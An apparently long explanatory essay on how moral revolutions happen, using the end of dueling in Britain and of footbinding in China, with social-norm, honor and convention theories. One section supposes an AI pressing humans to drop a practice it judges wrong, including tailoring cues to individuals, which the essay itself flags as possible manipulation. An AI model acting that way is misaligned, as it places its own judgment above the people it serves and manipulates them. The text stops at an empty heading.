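# How Moral Revolutions Happen: Dueling, Footbinding, Slavery and What an AI Could Do Without Force

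## What a moral revolution is and what has to be explained

A moral revolution is a large change in what people do and accept as right, completed within a few decades. Philosophers have written about such changes since the 1970s, usually comparing them to scientific revolutions as Thomas Kuhn described them. In his 2010 book *The Honor Code*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah examines three of them: the end of dueling in Britain, of footbinding in China, and of the slave trade and slavery in the British Empire.

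In his talk *How Moral Revolutions Happen*, Appiah was struck by how old the objections to dueling were. The Church had condemned it since the ninth century, English common law treated killing a man in a duel as murder, and the outcome had no bearing on which man was in the right. Gentlemen went on accepting challenges for some three hundred years anyway, and in 1829 the prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, fought a duel himself. By 1850, according to Appiah, people in England laughed at a man who issued a challenge.

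Footbinding has a similar history. From about the age of six, a girl had her toes bent under and her feet bandaged day and night until they set into a bowed, pointed shape about four inches long. The political scientist Gerry Mackie collected the record of attempts to stop it. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish the custom in 1665, with severe penalties, and again in 1847, and failed both times, according to Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*. Influential scholars condemned it throughout the nineteenth century with no visible effect. Then it went within a generation. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. (Those figures make sense only if they follow successive cohorts of girls, since many women bound decades earlier were still alive.)

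Slavery fits the pattern less well. The historian David Brion Davis, reviewing Appiah's book in The New York Review of Books, objected that slavery had met hardly any protest for millennia. Aristotle, Augustine and Aquinas accepted it as part of an imperfect world, and John Locke defended it in the Americas. Even the Quakers, who later led the campaign against it, held and traded slaves until they resolved to stop between 1758 and 1761. Many Britons first encountered antislavery arguments late in the eighteenth century, only a few years before the campaign began. So an explanation that assumes everyone had long known the moral case and ignored it works for dueling and footbinding but is doubtful for slavery.

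In a passage that Anisfield-Wolf Book Awards' *Kwame Anthony Appiah Speaks On National Honor At Severance Hall Lecture* (2013) quotes from the book, Appiah says that people were not "bowled over by new moral arguments." Most philosophers who have written on the subject agree that argument alone never causes a moral revolution. It could still contribute to one. Davis thinks the old arguments against dueling gained new force once Britain's class structure had shifted, which would make argument one of several necessary causes.

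### Two clocks

Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues surveyed the philosophical literature in *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (2022) and found disagreement about whether a moral revolution has to be fast. Appiah calls a moral revolution "a large change in a small time", while the bioethicist Robert Baker allows many generations between a new idea and a change in how a community behaves. Klenk and colleagues suggest the two views are compatible, because the preparation can be slow and the change in behavior sudden.

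Two measurements separate those phases. Lead time is the number of years from the first organized opposition to the start of rapid decline. Transition time is the number of years from the start of rapid decline until the practice is rare. Missionaries founded the first society against footbinding in 1874, and decline began among the upper classes of the larger cities soon after 1900, which gives a lead time of around 25 years. Judging by the Tinghsien figures, the transition took about 20. Lead time depends heavily on what counts as the first opposition. Counting from the edict of 1665 gives footbinding a lead time of more than two centuries. For slavery, the 80,000 Hours introduction to an interview with the historian Christopher Brown describes opposition growing into a widespread movement over 150 years, a far longer span than the one counted from the first antislavery societies of the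 1770s.

Baker also holds that a change counts as a moral revolution only if dissidents set out to cause it. Other philosophers disagree. A practical reason to side with them is that requiring dissidents in the definition means assuming from the start that campaigns matter.

### Belief, norm and behavior

Private beliefs, behavior and social norms can all change in a moral revolution, but they need not change together. A private belief is what a person thinks is right, and behavior is what the person does. A social norm is a rule people follow because they think others follow it and expect them to do the same.

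Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, gives exact conditions for the last of these. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a given kind of situation, and would prefer to follow it provided that two things hold:

1. They believe that enough other people follow it.
2. They believe that enough other people expect them to follow it. (For some members this has to include the prospect of punishment.)

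If a member loses either belief, the preference lapses. Members don't have to privately approve of the rule, so a norm can survive when most of the people obeying it dislike it. Bicchieri cites a survey of landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. Every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, which means that people share an opinion but each thinks they are nearly alone in it.

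Footbinding shows the same gap between belief and behavior, with a different cause. Mackie cites a missionary, writing in 1865, who met Chinese parents who thought the custom useless but kept to it so that their daughters could marry properly. People can also follow a norm that an observer wouldn't see in their behavior. Bicchieri describes the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people, who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help and create a debt. An observer would have seen almost no reciprocity among them, though they worked at night because of a norm of reciprocity.

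This partly resolves the original puzzle. Centuries of sermons and essays against a practice are mainly evidence of what their writers believed, and we can learn little from them about what an ordinary family thought its neighbors expected.

### Six candidate mechanisms

Appiah favors honor as the mechanism. He defined it for Big Think as an entitlement to respect under some code. An honor world is the group of people who share a code and want one another's respect. If the code changes so that a practice earns contempt, people may drop the practice for much the same reason they once kept it up, even if they have not changed their minds about whether it was cruel.

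Other practices may last because anyone who abandons them alone ends up worse off. A convention is a practice each person prefers to keep as long as nearly everyone else does, even if all would be better off with another. Mackie, borrowing a model from the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that footbinding was a convention of the marriage market. This account does not require shame. A family that stopped by itself would have harmed its daughter's marriage prospects, but families could avoid that harm by stopping together.

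Economic explanations attribute moral revolutions to changes in work and income. A practice may become unprofitable, or new kinds of work may change what families want from their children. Mackie reports, and rejects, a theory that footbinding ended because jobs, schools and better transport drew Chinese women away from the patriarchal household. The classic economic explanation for abolition is Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), which argued that Britain gave up the slave trade and then slavery because its Caribbean colonies were in decline. Klenk and colleagues note that philosophers of moral revolution have made little use of material causes like these, which is odd given how prominent they are in the study of political revolutions.

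Social movements are sustained campaigns outside formal institutions, in which people make demands on the authorities through repeated public acts such as petitions and marches. They can spread arguments, and they can also show how many people support a cause and how committed they are, which changes people's beliefs about one another. Appiah gives movements a large role in a separate chapter, *Making Change*, and argues there that a movement succeeds when it creates an identity people want to hold, such as "abolitionist".

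The contact hypothesis is the claim that meeting members of another group under suitable conditions reduces prejudice against them. It is a plausible explanation for the end of practices that rested on a low opinion of some group, as slavery did. It explains little about the end of dueling, because duelists fought their social equals.

A law can change behavior through its penalties or by signaling what others approve of, which is called its expressive effect. It may also only record a change that has already happened. China's new government banned footbinding in 1912, and in many places the ban succeeded where the imperial edicts had failed. But leading Chinese opinion had turned against the custom by 1908, so the ban's success does not show that it caused the change.

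### Telling the mechanisms apart

Most real cases probably involve several of these mechanisms, and Davis's main criticism of *The Honor Code* is that it relies too heavily on one. But the mechanisms lead to different predictions, so three kinds of evidence can distinguish them.

One thing to explain is timing. If Williams was right, the slave colonies should have declined before abolition. From the 1970s onward, Roger Anstey, Seymour Drescher and David Eltis examined the records and found that the British slave system was still expanding at the start of the nineteenth century, when Parliament was moving to outlaw the trade. This finding nearly rules out his version of the economic explanation, but not every version. Timing is also a problem for explanations based on argument, because an argument that had been available for decades cannot by itself explain why people organized when they did.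 In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown describes his book on abolition as an attempt to explain why the British movement formed in the late 1780s and not earlier. His explanation centers on the American Revolution and its aftermath.

The second kind is variation between places. Mackie uses it against the theory that patriarchy explains footbinding, since patriarchy was universal and footbinding was not. But some of his evidence favors an economic account of who took up the custom. By an estimate from 1835, between 50 and 80 percent of women had bound feet, depending on the locality, and the exceptions were among the poorest, wherever families needed women's work in the field or workshop. Mackie also found that the decline began at different dates in different places and was rapid wherever it began, as one would expect when people abandon a convention.

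Researchers can also run experiments that test single mechanisms, either on small groups or on customs that people still practice, by comparing people who received some treatment with people who did not. They cannot rerun the last years of the Qing dynasty without the missionaries. The scale of experiments is also a limitation, since a result from a few weeks among strangers may not carry over to a custom on which a family's standing depends.

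### What counts as force

Force means physical compulsion or the threat of it, including punishment by the state. Ridicule, gossip and ruined marriage prospects can hurt badly, but they are not force in this sense.

A legal ban involves force. People who petition for one may never threaten anyone, but if they succeed, courts and police do so on their behalf. British abolition happened in these two steps. Campaigners persuaded the public and Parliament, and Parliament then compelled the traders and, after 1833, the slave owners. Slavery itself ran on compulsion, so emancipation also removed a great deal of force. An account of how much force a moral revolution involved should therefore include the enforcement of the law as well as the campaign.

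### When a change counts as progress

The definition of a moral revolution does not require the change to be for the better, so we need a standard to judge whether a given revolution is progress. Baker counts the medical ethics of Nazi Germany as a moral revolution, and Klenk and colleagues suspect that philosophers have mostly picked examples they approve of.

The obvious standard for progress is that the later state of affairs is better than the earlier one. Musschenga and Meynen (2021), in *Moral Progress*, add that the earlier state must lead causally to the later one. An architect who alters a design at random and happens to improve it has not made progress. It is difficult to decide what counts as better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* recounts that European thinkers who measured every society by their own idea of freedom judged the others backward, and that colonial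 powers used this judgment.

The other standard judges a change by how it came about. The pragmatist philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposes it as a way to avoid assuming the answer one prefers. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she argues that if people reached a change by learning, we have reason to think it an improvement. They might learn by correcting a bias or through an experiment in living, a trial of a new social arrangement whose results people can use to judge a moral principle. Her example is the free labor systems that Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried after slavery.

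A change can meet one of the two standards without meeting the other. If Chinese officials gave up footbinding mainly because foreigners despised it, millions of girls were better off, but it is unclear that anyone had learned that crippling them was wrong. Appiah would dispute that description, because he says the officials wanted to deserve respect and saw that the custom was wrong. Still, any change driven by status could improve lives without teaching anyone that the old practice was wrong.

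### The question about AI

Suppose a capable AI system judged a common human practice to be wrong but would not force anyone to give it up. What could it do?

An AI that has renounced force could still argue, but argument would have achieved little with people like the parents of 1865, who already agreed and bound their daughters' feet anyway. It could also tell the landlords of Oregon what other landlords thought, help families who wanted to stop find one another and stop together, or work for a movement. It could press for a ban too, but it would then be relying on other people's force, and it is hard to say whether that is consistent with having renounced force.

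Bicchieri points out that small cues can bring a norm to mind. Posters on the Italian coast, for example, ask sailors not to pollute "your" sea, while Swedish appeals speak of "our" environment. An AI system that knew which word would work on which person could change a great deal of behavior without threatening anybody. But it might also be manipulating them, meaning influencing them in a way that bypasses or exploits their reasoning, usually without their knowledge. The system's judgment could also be mistaken, and avoiding force would not keep that mistake from doing harm. Footbinding was harmful, and it spread largely because people imitated the powerful, from the imperial palace to the upper classes and then to much of the rest of China.

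## Honor and status: how dueling ended in Britain

In March 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, challenged the Earl of Winchilsea to a duel. Wellington's government was lifting legal restrictions on Catholics, and Winchilsea, who opposed this, had publicly accused the duke of dishonesty and refused to apologize. Wellington fired first and missed, perhaps on purpose, and the earl then shot into the air. According to Davis's review in The New York Review of Books, if Wellington had killed Winchilsea, he would have stood trial before the House of Lords and, at the very least, would have had to leave the cabinet. Wellington didn't even approve of dueling, but Appiah argues that he was defending his honor as a gentleman. *The Honor Code* (2010) is largely about what that kind of honor means and how it could stop being a reason to fight.

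### Appiah's theory

Appiah argues from five premises:

1. Honor, the entitlement to respect, can come from who a man is, as it did for an English gentleman, or from what he has done. He loses it by breaking the code.
2. What the code requires of people depends on their social identity. An eighteenth-century gentleman had to accept a challenge from another gentleman. If a man of lower rank challenged him, the correct response was to beat the man with a horsewhip, because riding was a mark of rank.
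3. The respect that matters comes from a particular honor world. For a duelist this meant other gentlemen, and the disapproval of clergymen counted for much less.
4. A person with a sense of honor wants to deserve respect as well as to receive it. He accepts the standard by which his peers judge him, so their contempt is hard to shrug off.
5. Honor and morality are separate. A code can require something that the people who follow it believe to be wrong.

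If these premises are right, moral, religious and legal objections can be correct and widely known without ending a practice that the honor code requires. The practice ends when it begins to bring dishonor. *The Life of Honor* (Appiah, 2012) describes such a reversal in Britain, where the fear of losing respect went from being a reason to duel to being a reason not to.

The theory also relies on a distinction between two kinds of respect, which Appiah takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Esteem is a favorable judgment of someone against a standard, and it comes in degrees. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person, such as their authority as a judge or their humanity. Few people in Britain had more esteem than Wellington, who had beaten Napoleon at Waterloo. But Winchilsea's insult threatened Wellington's standing as a gentleman, which a man either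 had or didn't have, and military glory couldn't replace it. This helps explain why men risked death over remarks that look trivial.

Critics have attacked the distinction from opposite sides. Mansfield (2011), in *Shame*, argues that nobody can recognize a person's status without judging whether he deserves it, so all honor involves ranking people. Fischer (2011), in his review *Honor Code*, thinks basic respect need not include any good opinion of the person. Winchilsea was free to think badly of the duke, but he gave offense by failing to treat him as a fellow gentleman. Fischer seems to be right about dueling, since a loser who had kept his nerve was still a gentleman even if his opponent did not admire him.

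Fischer also finds a tension in the fifth premise. Appiah says that honor and morality are separate, but he also says that footbinding and slavery came to seem shameful partly because they were wrong. His answer is that an honor code's standards are sometimes moral. A moral argument that fails to move people directly could therefore still change what they find contemptible. This matters least for dueling, because gentlemen could have come to despise it for a nonmoral reason, such as people they considered beneath them taking it up.

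### Why a gentleman who disapproved still fought

*The taming of the duel* (Shoemaker, 2002) describes men who fought because they feared looking like cowards. Two attorneys, friends who had quarreled while drinking, went ahead with a duel although others tried to reconcile them. The *Gentleman's Magazine* blamed an absurd fear of what people might say. Lord Camelford believed that his opponent, a Captain Best, was the finest shot in England, so any concession would have looked like cowardice. He rejected every attempt to settle their dispute, and Best killed him in the duel.

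Army officers had even less choice. *Killing with Courtesy* (2008), a study of English duelists between 1785 and 1845, mentions a Captain Bulkley who asked for an official inquiry into another officer's offensive behavior. His fellow officers refused to speak to him until he fought the man. These cases meet Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm, since each man expected the others to fight and knew they expected it of him.

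Economists have put this reasoning into models in which the duel is a costly signal. A signal of this kind is informative because people who lack the quality in question would find it too expensive to send. Kingston and Wright (2010), in *The Deadliest of Games*, model dueling as a game that pairs of players, matched at random, play again and again. The quality on display is honest dealing. Where lenders relied on a borrower's character instead of his accounts, an accusation of lying could make them all demand their money at once. The game then goes like this:

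1. One man calls another a liar.
2. The accused man uses a friend, his second, to seek a retraction. If he cannot get one, he decides whether to issue a challenge.
3. The accuser must either risk his life or admit that he lied.

If either man backs down, his credit suffers. *The Deadlist [sic] of Games* presents a simpler model, in which each player's best choice depends on the harm of fighting (F), the harm of shame (S) and the value of courage (C). In the simplest case, a man fights if F is smaller than S + C. Moral doubts might add to F, but if S includes the loss of his livelihood, those doubts would have to be very strong to change his choice.

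In *The Duel of Honor*, Allen and Reed (2006) propose that the duel tested for a different hidden quality, investment in social capital, meaning the ties and reputation that supported political deals. They treat the duel as a screen, a test that separates people whom observers cannot otherwise tell apart. In their model, a man who had put years into his standing among gentlemen had more to lose by exclusion than by facing a pistol, so he would accept a challenge that a man who had invested little would decline. The model could explain three odd features of dueling: its strict rules, the exclusion of some classes of people, and a death rate that fell over time.

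In the models, accepting a challenge could be sensible even for a man who thought the custom absurd. Appiah's gentleman wants to deserve respect, while the models require only that he want other people to trust him. Mansfield objects to this sort of reduction because he thinks a man who wants only the reputation is seeking gain rather than honor. The historical record can't easily settle which motive gentlemen had, because either would have led them to fight.

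The credit theory predicts that dueling should survive where credit depends on personal reputation. According to Kingston and Wright, it faded early in the northern United States, where banks lent on formal terms, and flourished in the South, where planters borrowed on their reputations. Imperial Germany is hard for the theory to explain, because it had some of the largest modern banks in the world, yet its officers and professional men kept dueling.

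### How dueling became less deadly

By Wellington's time the duel was much safer than it had once been. Shoemaker compared surviving accounts of duels in the London area from 1660 to 1800. More than a fifth of the men who fought with swords died, and another quarter came away wounded. Pistols replaced swords in the second half of the eighteenth century, and the risk of death with pistols was about a third as high. Both rates probably exaggerate the danger, because a duel in which nobody got hurt was less likely to leave a record. The comparison between them is more reliable. (Kingston and Wright guess that a duelist had about an even chance of surviving, which is far too low for London.)

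Pistols were not inherently safer, and gunsmiths kept making them more accurate, but duelists deliberately gave up most of that accuracy. They thought it improper to use a rifled barrel, practice beforehand or take careful aim, and they kept the pistol pointed at the ground until just before firing. In 1711 Richard Thornhill and Sir Cholmley Deering walked toward each other and fired from about four yards, and Deering died. In the second half of the century, duelists typically stood ten paces apart. In 72 of the 78 duels for which Shoemaker knows the number of shots, each man fired only once or twice.

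The role of the seconds changed too. In the late seventeenth century they often drew their swords and joined the fight. A hundred years later their job was to arrange an apology or, if that failed, to stop the duel as soon as each man had faced the other's fire. When the prime minister William Pitt met the politician George Tierney on Putney Heath in 1798, Pitt fired his second shot into the air and the seconds declared honor satisfied. Shoemaker concludes that the purpose of a duel had shifted from beating an opponent to showing courage in front of him.

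Duels also moved out of sight. Of 34 early duels in the sample, more than a third took place inside the city, in streets, taverns and houses. By the last quarter of the eighteenth century, nearly all took place beyond the built-up area, partly because ordinary Londoners kept interfering. One summer morning, about ten people bathing in the Serpentine, the lake in Hyde Park, saw two Americans preparing to fight. A herb-seller's servant ran to stop them, along with several others who were still naked, but they arrived too late and one of the Americans died.

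These changes did not end dueling and could have prolonged it. A safer duel means a smaller F, so the economists' inequality predicts that more men would have been willing to fight. If the custom collapsed anyway, either F rose again for another reason, such as punishment, or S fell because a man could refuse without shame. Appiah's theory is that S fell, and the main alternative is that the state raised F.

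### The 1840s

In 1840 the Earl of Cardigan shot and wounded Captain Harvey Tuckett, a former officer of his regiment, in a duel on Wimbledon Common. Cardigan stood trial before the House of Lords the next year. The prosecution failed to prove Tuckett's full name, and Cardigan's fellow peers acquitted him.

Organized opposition followed almost at once. *Dueling, Conflicting Masculinities, and the Victorian Gentleman* (2017) describes two societies. The Association for the Discouragement of Duelling, founded in early 1842, admitted only men, by personal invitation, and worked through circulars and letters to newspapers. The Association for the Suppression of Duelling, founded in 1843, was open to subscribers but boasted of their high rank. A temperance campaigner suggested recruiting women, on the grounds that their opinion carried weight with the young men most likely to fight, but neither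 society took the advice.

In July 1843 Lieutenant Munro killed his brother-in-law, Lieutenant-Colonel Fawcett, in a duel. This time the government acted, though not by passing a new criminal law. The prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, explained the decision on 27 February 1844, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. The government had refused Fawcett's widow the pension she applied for, which she would have received if he had died in any other way. Munro, who had not come forward to answer the charge, lost his place in the army. Peel saw no defect in the existing law and thought that dueling was already in decline. When Thomas Duncombe, a member of Parliament, asked whether the government would also keep removing officers who refused to duel, Peel declined to answer.

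The government responded later that year by revising the Articles of War, the army's disciplinary code. An officer who sent or accepted a challenge, or who taunted another man for refusing one, could now lose his commission. The revised articles also declared that honorable men could properly apologize for an insult and accept an apology. With this declaration, the government tried to persuade officers that their honor world no longer expected them to fight.

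A few more duels followed. *Unshackling a great notion* (Reisz, 2010), an interview with Appiah, describes one from 1851 in which Sir William Gregory was prepared to fight over the concealed ownership of a horse. His second wondered whether death was the right penalty for lying about a horse. In 1852 the two members of Parliament for Canterbury fought what was probably the last duel between Englishmen in England. They and their seconds had to share the only cab at the station, and *The Times* made fun of them.

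The evidence for how quickly dueling declined is indirect. *Killing with Courtesy* cites figures showing that shootings in Kent fell from 17 percent of homicides in the 1830s to 2 percent in the 1840s. The figures include all shootings, so the decline of dueling may explain only part of the drop. Still, they are consistent with dueling having become rare within about twenty years of Wellington's duel.

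### Rival explanations

Many historians give the middle class most of the credit for ending dueling. Donna Andrew argues that a new commercial class rejected the aristocratic idea of a gentleman and substituted its own, and James Kelly says much the same about Ireland. In *Analysing honour*, Harvey (2011) goes further and argues that the explanation doesn't need honor, because a rising capitalist class was displacing the aristocracy and aristocratic customs disappeared with it. The timing fits this view, since the Reform Act of 1832 gave the middle class more power and dueling was close to extinct twenty years later.

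But the class explanation doesn't show why middle-class opinion came to count among gentlemen. By the rules of the old code, a duke had no reason to care what a cotton manufacturer thought of him. The men in the anti-dueling societies were proud of their rank, and Wellington later joined one. Appiah suggests that the honor world grew. He accepts much of the class explanation, following the historian V. G. Kiernan, and adds that businessmen and officials entered public life and became people whose respect a gentleman needed. A popular press also let everybody read about the same quarrels. In this account, class is the reason the honor code changed, so the two explanations are compatible.

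According to the best-known story, ridicule ended dueling. Sir Francis Bacon, prosecuting duelists in 1614, predicted that gentlemen would stop dueling once barbers and butchers adopted the practice. In 1859 the politician Richard Cobden recalled that some linen drapers' assistants had gone out one Sunday morning to fight a duel, and he said the upper classes had found dueling infamous ever since.

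The evidence for Cobden's story is thin. *Killing with Courtesy* finds firm evidence of only seven duels involving lawyers between 1800 and 1840, and merchants seem to have dueled very rarely. Many reports of dueling tradesmen look like jokes. In 1786 *The Times* told of two tailors who met in Hyde Park to settle a rivalry in love, and in 1791 it printed exactly the same story.

Ridicule, like the moral objections, began too early to explain the end of dueling by itself. Newspapers were laughing at dueling tailors sixty years before the custom died, and Shoemaker cites an eighteenth-century report of two hairdressers whose seconds loaded the pistols with half-boiled potatoes. Perhaps the target mattered. A joke about a tailor who fights like a gentleman doesn't threaten the gentleman's honor, and may even flatter him. By 1829 cartoonists were drawing the prime minister, and in 1852 *The Times*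 mocked members of Parliament.

Shoemaker emphasizes that gentlemen had acquired other ways to defend their names. They could sue or publish their side of a quarrel in a newspaper. The later record suggests that many found these substitutes poor. Reporters attended the trials, so a lawsuit spread the insult to far more people than had originally heard it. Even the Association for the Discouragement of Duelling conceded that society needed some other way to settle such disputes. Prince Albert favored a court of honor on the Prussian model, but Britain never set one up. Dueling disappeared without a good replacement, so one cannot have been essential.

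English kings had opposed dueling since James I, but according to Shoemaker, courts pardoned men who had killed by the rules or convicted them of manslaughter with a token punishment. Peel had little reason to expect more from another criminal statute. However, the government employed army officers and could take away a commission or a pension without persuading a jury. Officers were also a large share of the men who still fought duels. The measures of 1844 probably sped up the end of dueling, though the decline had already begun. They involved some force, but much less than the laws that had failed for two centuries, which had always allowed hanging.

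### Whether the code changed or only the practice

An 1862 case suggests that English gentlemen still held the ideas behind dueling after they had given up the practice. Captain Arthur Robertson of the Fourth Dragoon Guards was walking into his club when a man with whom he had quarreled about money called him a blackguard and threatened to horsewhip him in front of his regiment. Robertson ignored it. His commanding officer told him to provoke the man publicly into a duel, and when he refused, his fellow officers tried to drive him out. The army then put Robertson on trial for failing to defend his reputation, and the trial lasted 28 days. The Articles of War had made it an offense to taunt a man for not fighting eighteen years earlier.

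In the same month the Irish member of Parliament Daniel O'Donaghue tried to challenge Sir Robert Peel, the late prime minister's son, to a duel for implying in a debate that O'Donaghue was a traitor. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, intercepted the challenge and lectured O'Donaghue's second on the rules of the House. *The Times* and *Punch* portrayed O'Donaghue as a Celtic savage. Several London weeklies blamed Peel, who had himself acted as a second in a duel in 1851.

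*Dueling, Conflicting Masculinities, and the Victorian Gentleman* uses the newspaper debate that followed to question whether a peaceful middle-class ideal had ever replaced the older one. The *Daily Telegraph* admitted that a civilian had no good response to a gross insult. The *Morning Post* thought the abolition of dueling "should have been postponed until it could have been replaced." After the recent Crimean War and a French invasion scare, many readers again admired martial men. According to the article, a gentleman was expected to be unafraid to fight a duel even though he was not supposed to fight one.

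Part of the code had clearly survived, since a gentleman still had to answer an insult, but people no longer agreed that the answer was a duel. Robertson's regiment despised him for not fighting, while the court acquitted him and the public took his side. The nostalgia for dueling did not revive it either. A man could write that dueling had improved manners and still have no intention of fighting, because he no longer expected other gentlemen to demand it of him. This change in expectations was narrower than a new understanding of honor, but it was enough to keep dueling from coming back.

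Dueling lasted into the twentieth century in France, Germany and Italy, which counts against several of the rival explanations. German lawyers, doctors, professors and journalists fought duels, so a large and confident middle class does not always reject the custom. In France, republicans came to see willingness to duel as part of being a free citizen. Contrary to Bacon's prediction, the nobility in these countries did not abandon dueling in disgust as it spread to other classes, where it gave newcomers a way to show that they were any nobleman's equal. The German state was also strong, so state weakness cannot explain why dueling survived there.

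Danger doesn't explain the difference between countries either. *Killing with Courtesy* cites a count of 3,918 duels in Italy between 1879 and 1899 that caused twenty deaths. Mark Twain joked that the real risk in a French duel was catching cold, because the duelists always fought outdoors. So a duel could become almost harmless, and foreigners could laugh at it, but it could still serve its purpose at home. Britain differed in that a man could decline a challenge and remain a gentleman, as Appiah's theory predicts.

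### Where the new honor came from

Davis's most damaging objection is that Appiah doesn't explain the change on which his theory depends. Some critics in 1829 said that fighting Winchilsea was beneath Wellington's dignity and that he should have treated the insult with contempt. These critics already had the new idea of honor, but according to Davis, Appiah doesn't say where they got it or how long it lasted. Without that explanation, the theory is close to the claim that gentlemen stopped dueling when they came to look down on it.

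The best reply comes from Shoemaker's evidence. Over the eighteenth century, elite men learned to judge one another by politeness and feeling, and they came to see honor more as a matter of conscience and less as something that other people confer. This showed in their duels long before they stopped fighting them, as they avoided taking aim and chose seconds who would make peace. Critics of dueling also appealed to honor, arguing that refusing a challenge took more courage than accepting one. By the time the class structure shifted in the 1830s, many gentlemen already half believed in an alternative code. In 1852 John Henry Newman wrote that a gentleman is almost by definition "one who never inflicts pain."

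The reply makes honor less important than it is in Appiah's book. If manners, religion and class changed the code, and the code then changed what gentlemen did, honor was only the last in a series of causes. The reply also restores some of the influence that Appiah denied to moral argument. Evangelicals such as William Wilberforce, who attacked dueling in 1797 for putting the favor of men before that of God, belonged to the movement that was changing the idea of a gentleman. Appiah can accept this, and he more or less does in *The Life of Honor*, which names the spread of evangelical religion as one of the forces that turned the political class against dueling.

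The treatment of men who refused to fight is evidence of whether the code had changed. If the end of dueling were the only evidence, the theory would still be empty. In 1785 the officers around Captain Bulkley would not speak to him until he dueled, and nobody seems to have stopped them. In 1862 another regiment treated Captain Robertson much the same way, but this time the regiment had to explain itself in the newspapers.

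## Marriage customs and household work: how footbinding ended in China and Taiwan

An English officer who refused a duel risked his own reputation, but a Chinese mother who left her daughter's feet unbound thought she was risking the girl's marriage. The girl was usually about six and had no say. Appiah also explains the end of footbinding by honor, in this case China's honor among nations. But most of the evidence that scholars have collected concerns whom a daughter could marry and what work she could do.

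*Bound Feet, Young Hands* (Bossen and Gates 2017) draws on interviews with about 1,800 elderly women in rural China. One woman, from Luochuan in the northwest, said her mother bound her feet when she was seven, in a field of flowering buckwheat. Her mother hit her when she cried and warned her that no family would want a bride with such big feet, then made her walk home and spin. Neighbors brought cotton to the house and paid for the finished thread with money or steamed bread. Scholars still disagree about whether marriage prospects or the need for girls' labor kept the custom going.

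### How binding worked

In its severe form, binding eventually broke the arch, which produced the tiny "lotus" foot. The damage was essentially permanent, and a woman who later took off the bandages might find it painful or impossible to walk without them. A milder form, sometimes called "cucumber" feet, bent the toes under but left the arch whole. A woman could unbind these feet and, after a painful period, walk much as other women did. Many village girls had their feet bound for some years and then unbound. Bossen and Gates estimate that nearly 200 million women grew up with bound feet in the nineteenth century, though they admit that this figure involves a good deal of guesswork.

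Few girls wanted their feet bound. For *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012), Melissa Brown, Bossen, Gates and colleagues asked women in Sichuan province how they had felt about it. Of the 3,302 who answered, 44 percent said they had resisted and 20 percent said they had agreed. A woman they call Ms. Xu, born in 1915, fought her mother over it for nine years. Her father took her side and beat her mother for crippling the girl. Her mother kept rebinding the feet because she feared Xu would never find a mother-in-law, and gave up only when Xu was fifteen. Xu later married a cousin. Footbinding therefore relied on force, nearly all of it from mothers, so anyone who wanted to end the practice without adding more force had to persuade them.

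### The campaign

Missionaries founded the first society against footbinding in 1874 for their own converts. They borrowed a method from the American temperance movement, whose members publicly pledged to give up alcohol. Members of the new society promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet.

Western women founded the national Natural Foot Society in Shanghai in 1895 to reach educated and wealthy Chinese who were not Christians. Two years later Chinese reformers set up an Anti-Footbinding Society, also in Shanghai, which eventually had 300,000 members, according to Mackie. By 1908 a committee of Chinese women had taken over leadership of the Natural Foot Society.

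Besides collecting pledges, the societies taught people about the harm binding did to the body and the advantages of natural feet. They also said that no other country bound its women's feet and that foreigners were laughing at China for it. This last appeal also demeaned the women. The reformer Liang Qichao described women with bound feet as parasites, and this became the standard view. Decades later, women who had spun thread for their families throughout childhood told Melissa Brown and colleagues that they had never worked.

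The appeal to China's standing probably mattered to officials and merchants who dealt with foreigners, but it is less clear why it would have mattered to a farmer's wife in Sichuan. According to *How moral progress happens*, a case study from the Effective Altruism Forum, the evidence on the campaigns comes mostly from the societies' own membership records, pamphlets and letters, and the main reason to think the campaigns caused the decline is that they came before the official bans. The Anti-Footbinding Society was also small for a country of about 450 million people. Even if each member represented a family of five, it reached only about one family in 300. A group of that size could have mattered only if its members lived close enough together for their children to marry one another.

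### Why no family could stop alone

Mackie thinks footbinding began as a way for emperors and other rich men to keep their many consorts from straying. Families who hoped to place a daughter in a richer household copied the practice, and the families below them copied it in turn. By the nineteenth century, an ordinary farmer with one wife had little reason to want her hobbled, and he was worse off because a crippled wife was less healthy and could do less work. But he had come to expect a respectable bride to have bound feet, and her parents knew this.

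Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, also tie the spread of footbinding to marriage, though they explain its beginning differently. During the Song dynasty (960–1279), the state came to fill most of its posts by examination, so talented men could rise whatever their family background. Because women could rise only by marrying such men, families competed harder for sons-in-law. If this explanation is right, footbinding should have been more common where the state allowed more men to pass. Comparing counties, Fan and Wu estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in a county's exam quota (roughly the typical gap between a county and the average) raised the prevalence of footbinding by 17 percentage points. They also found less footbinding where the land suited rice better than wheat, since rice needed more work from women in the fields. This effect was smaller, at 5.7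 points per standard deviation.

Once nearly everyone bound their daughters' feet, the custom could outlast its original cause. Mackie compares it to the convention of driving on one side of the road. In 1967 Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right early one Sunday morning. Even if every Swede had preferred the right beforehand, a driver who switched alone would have risked a head-on crash.

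Families also believed that binding was good for a girl's health and fertility. Mackie calls this kind of belief a trap, because people think it is too risky to test. A family with doubts would have had to raise a daughter with natural feet and wait to see whether she married and had children. If the belief was true, her health and fertility would have suffered. In a town where every respectable woman had bound feet, families also had no similar women with natural feet to observe. News that women elsewhere in the world had natural feet and healthy children provided that evidence without any Chinese family having to take the risk.

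The pledge was meant to secure husbands for daughters with unbound feet. If members had promised only not to bind their daughters' feet, they would have raised girls whom nobody had agreed to marry, so they also promised that their sons would not marry women with bound feet. Members still gave something up, because their children had fewer people to choose from, and whether that was worth it depended on how many others joined.

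### A worked example

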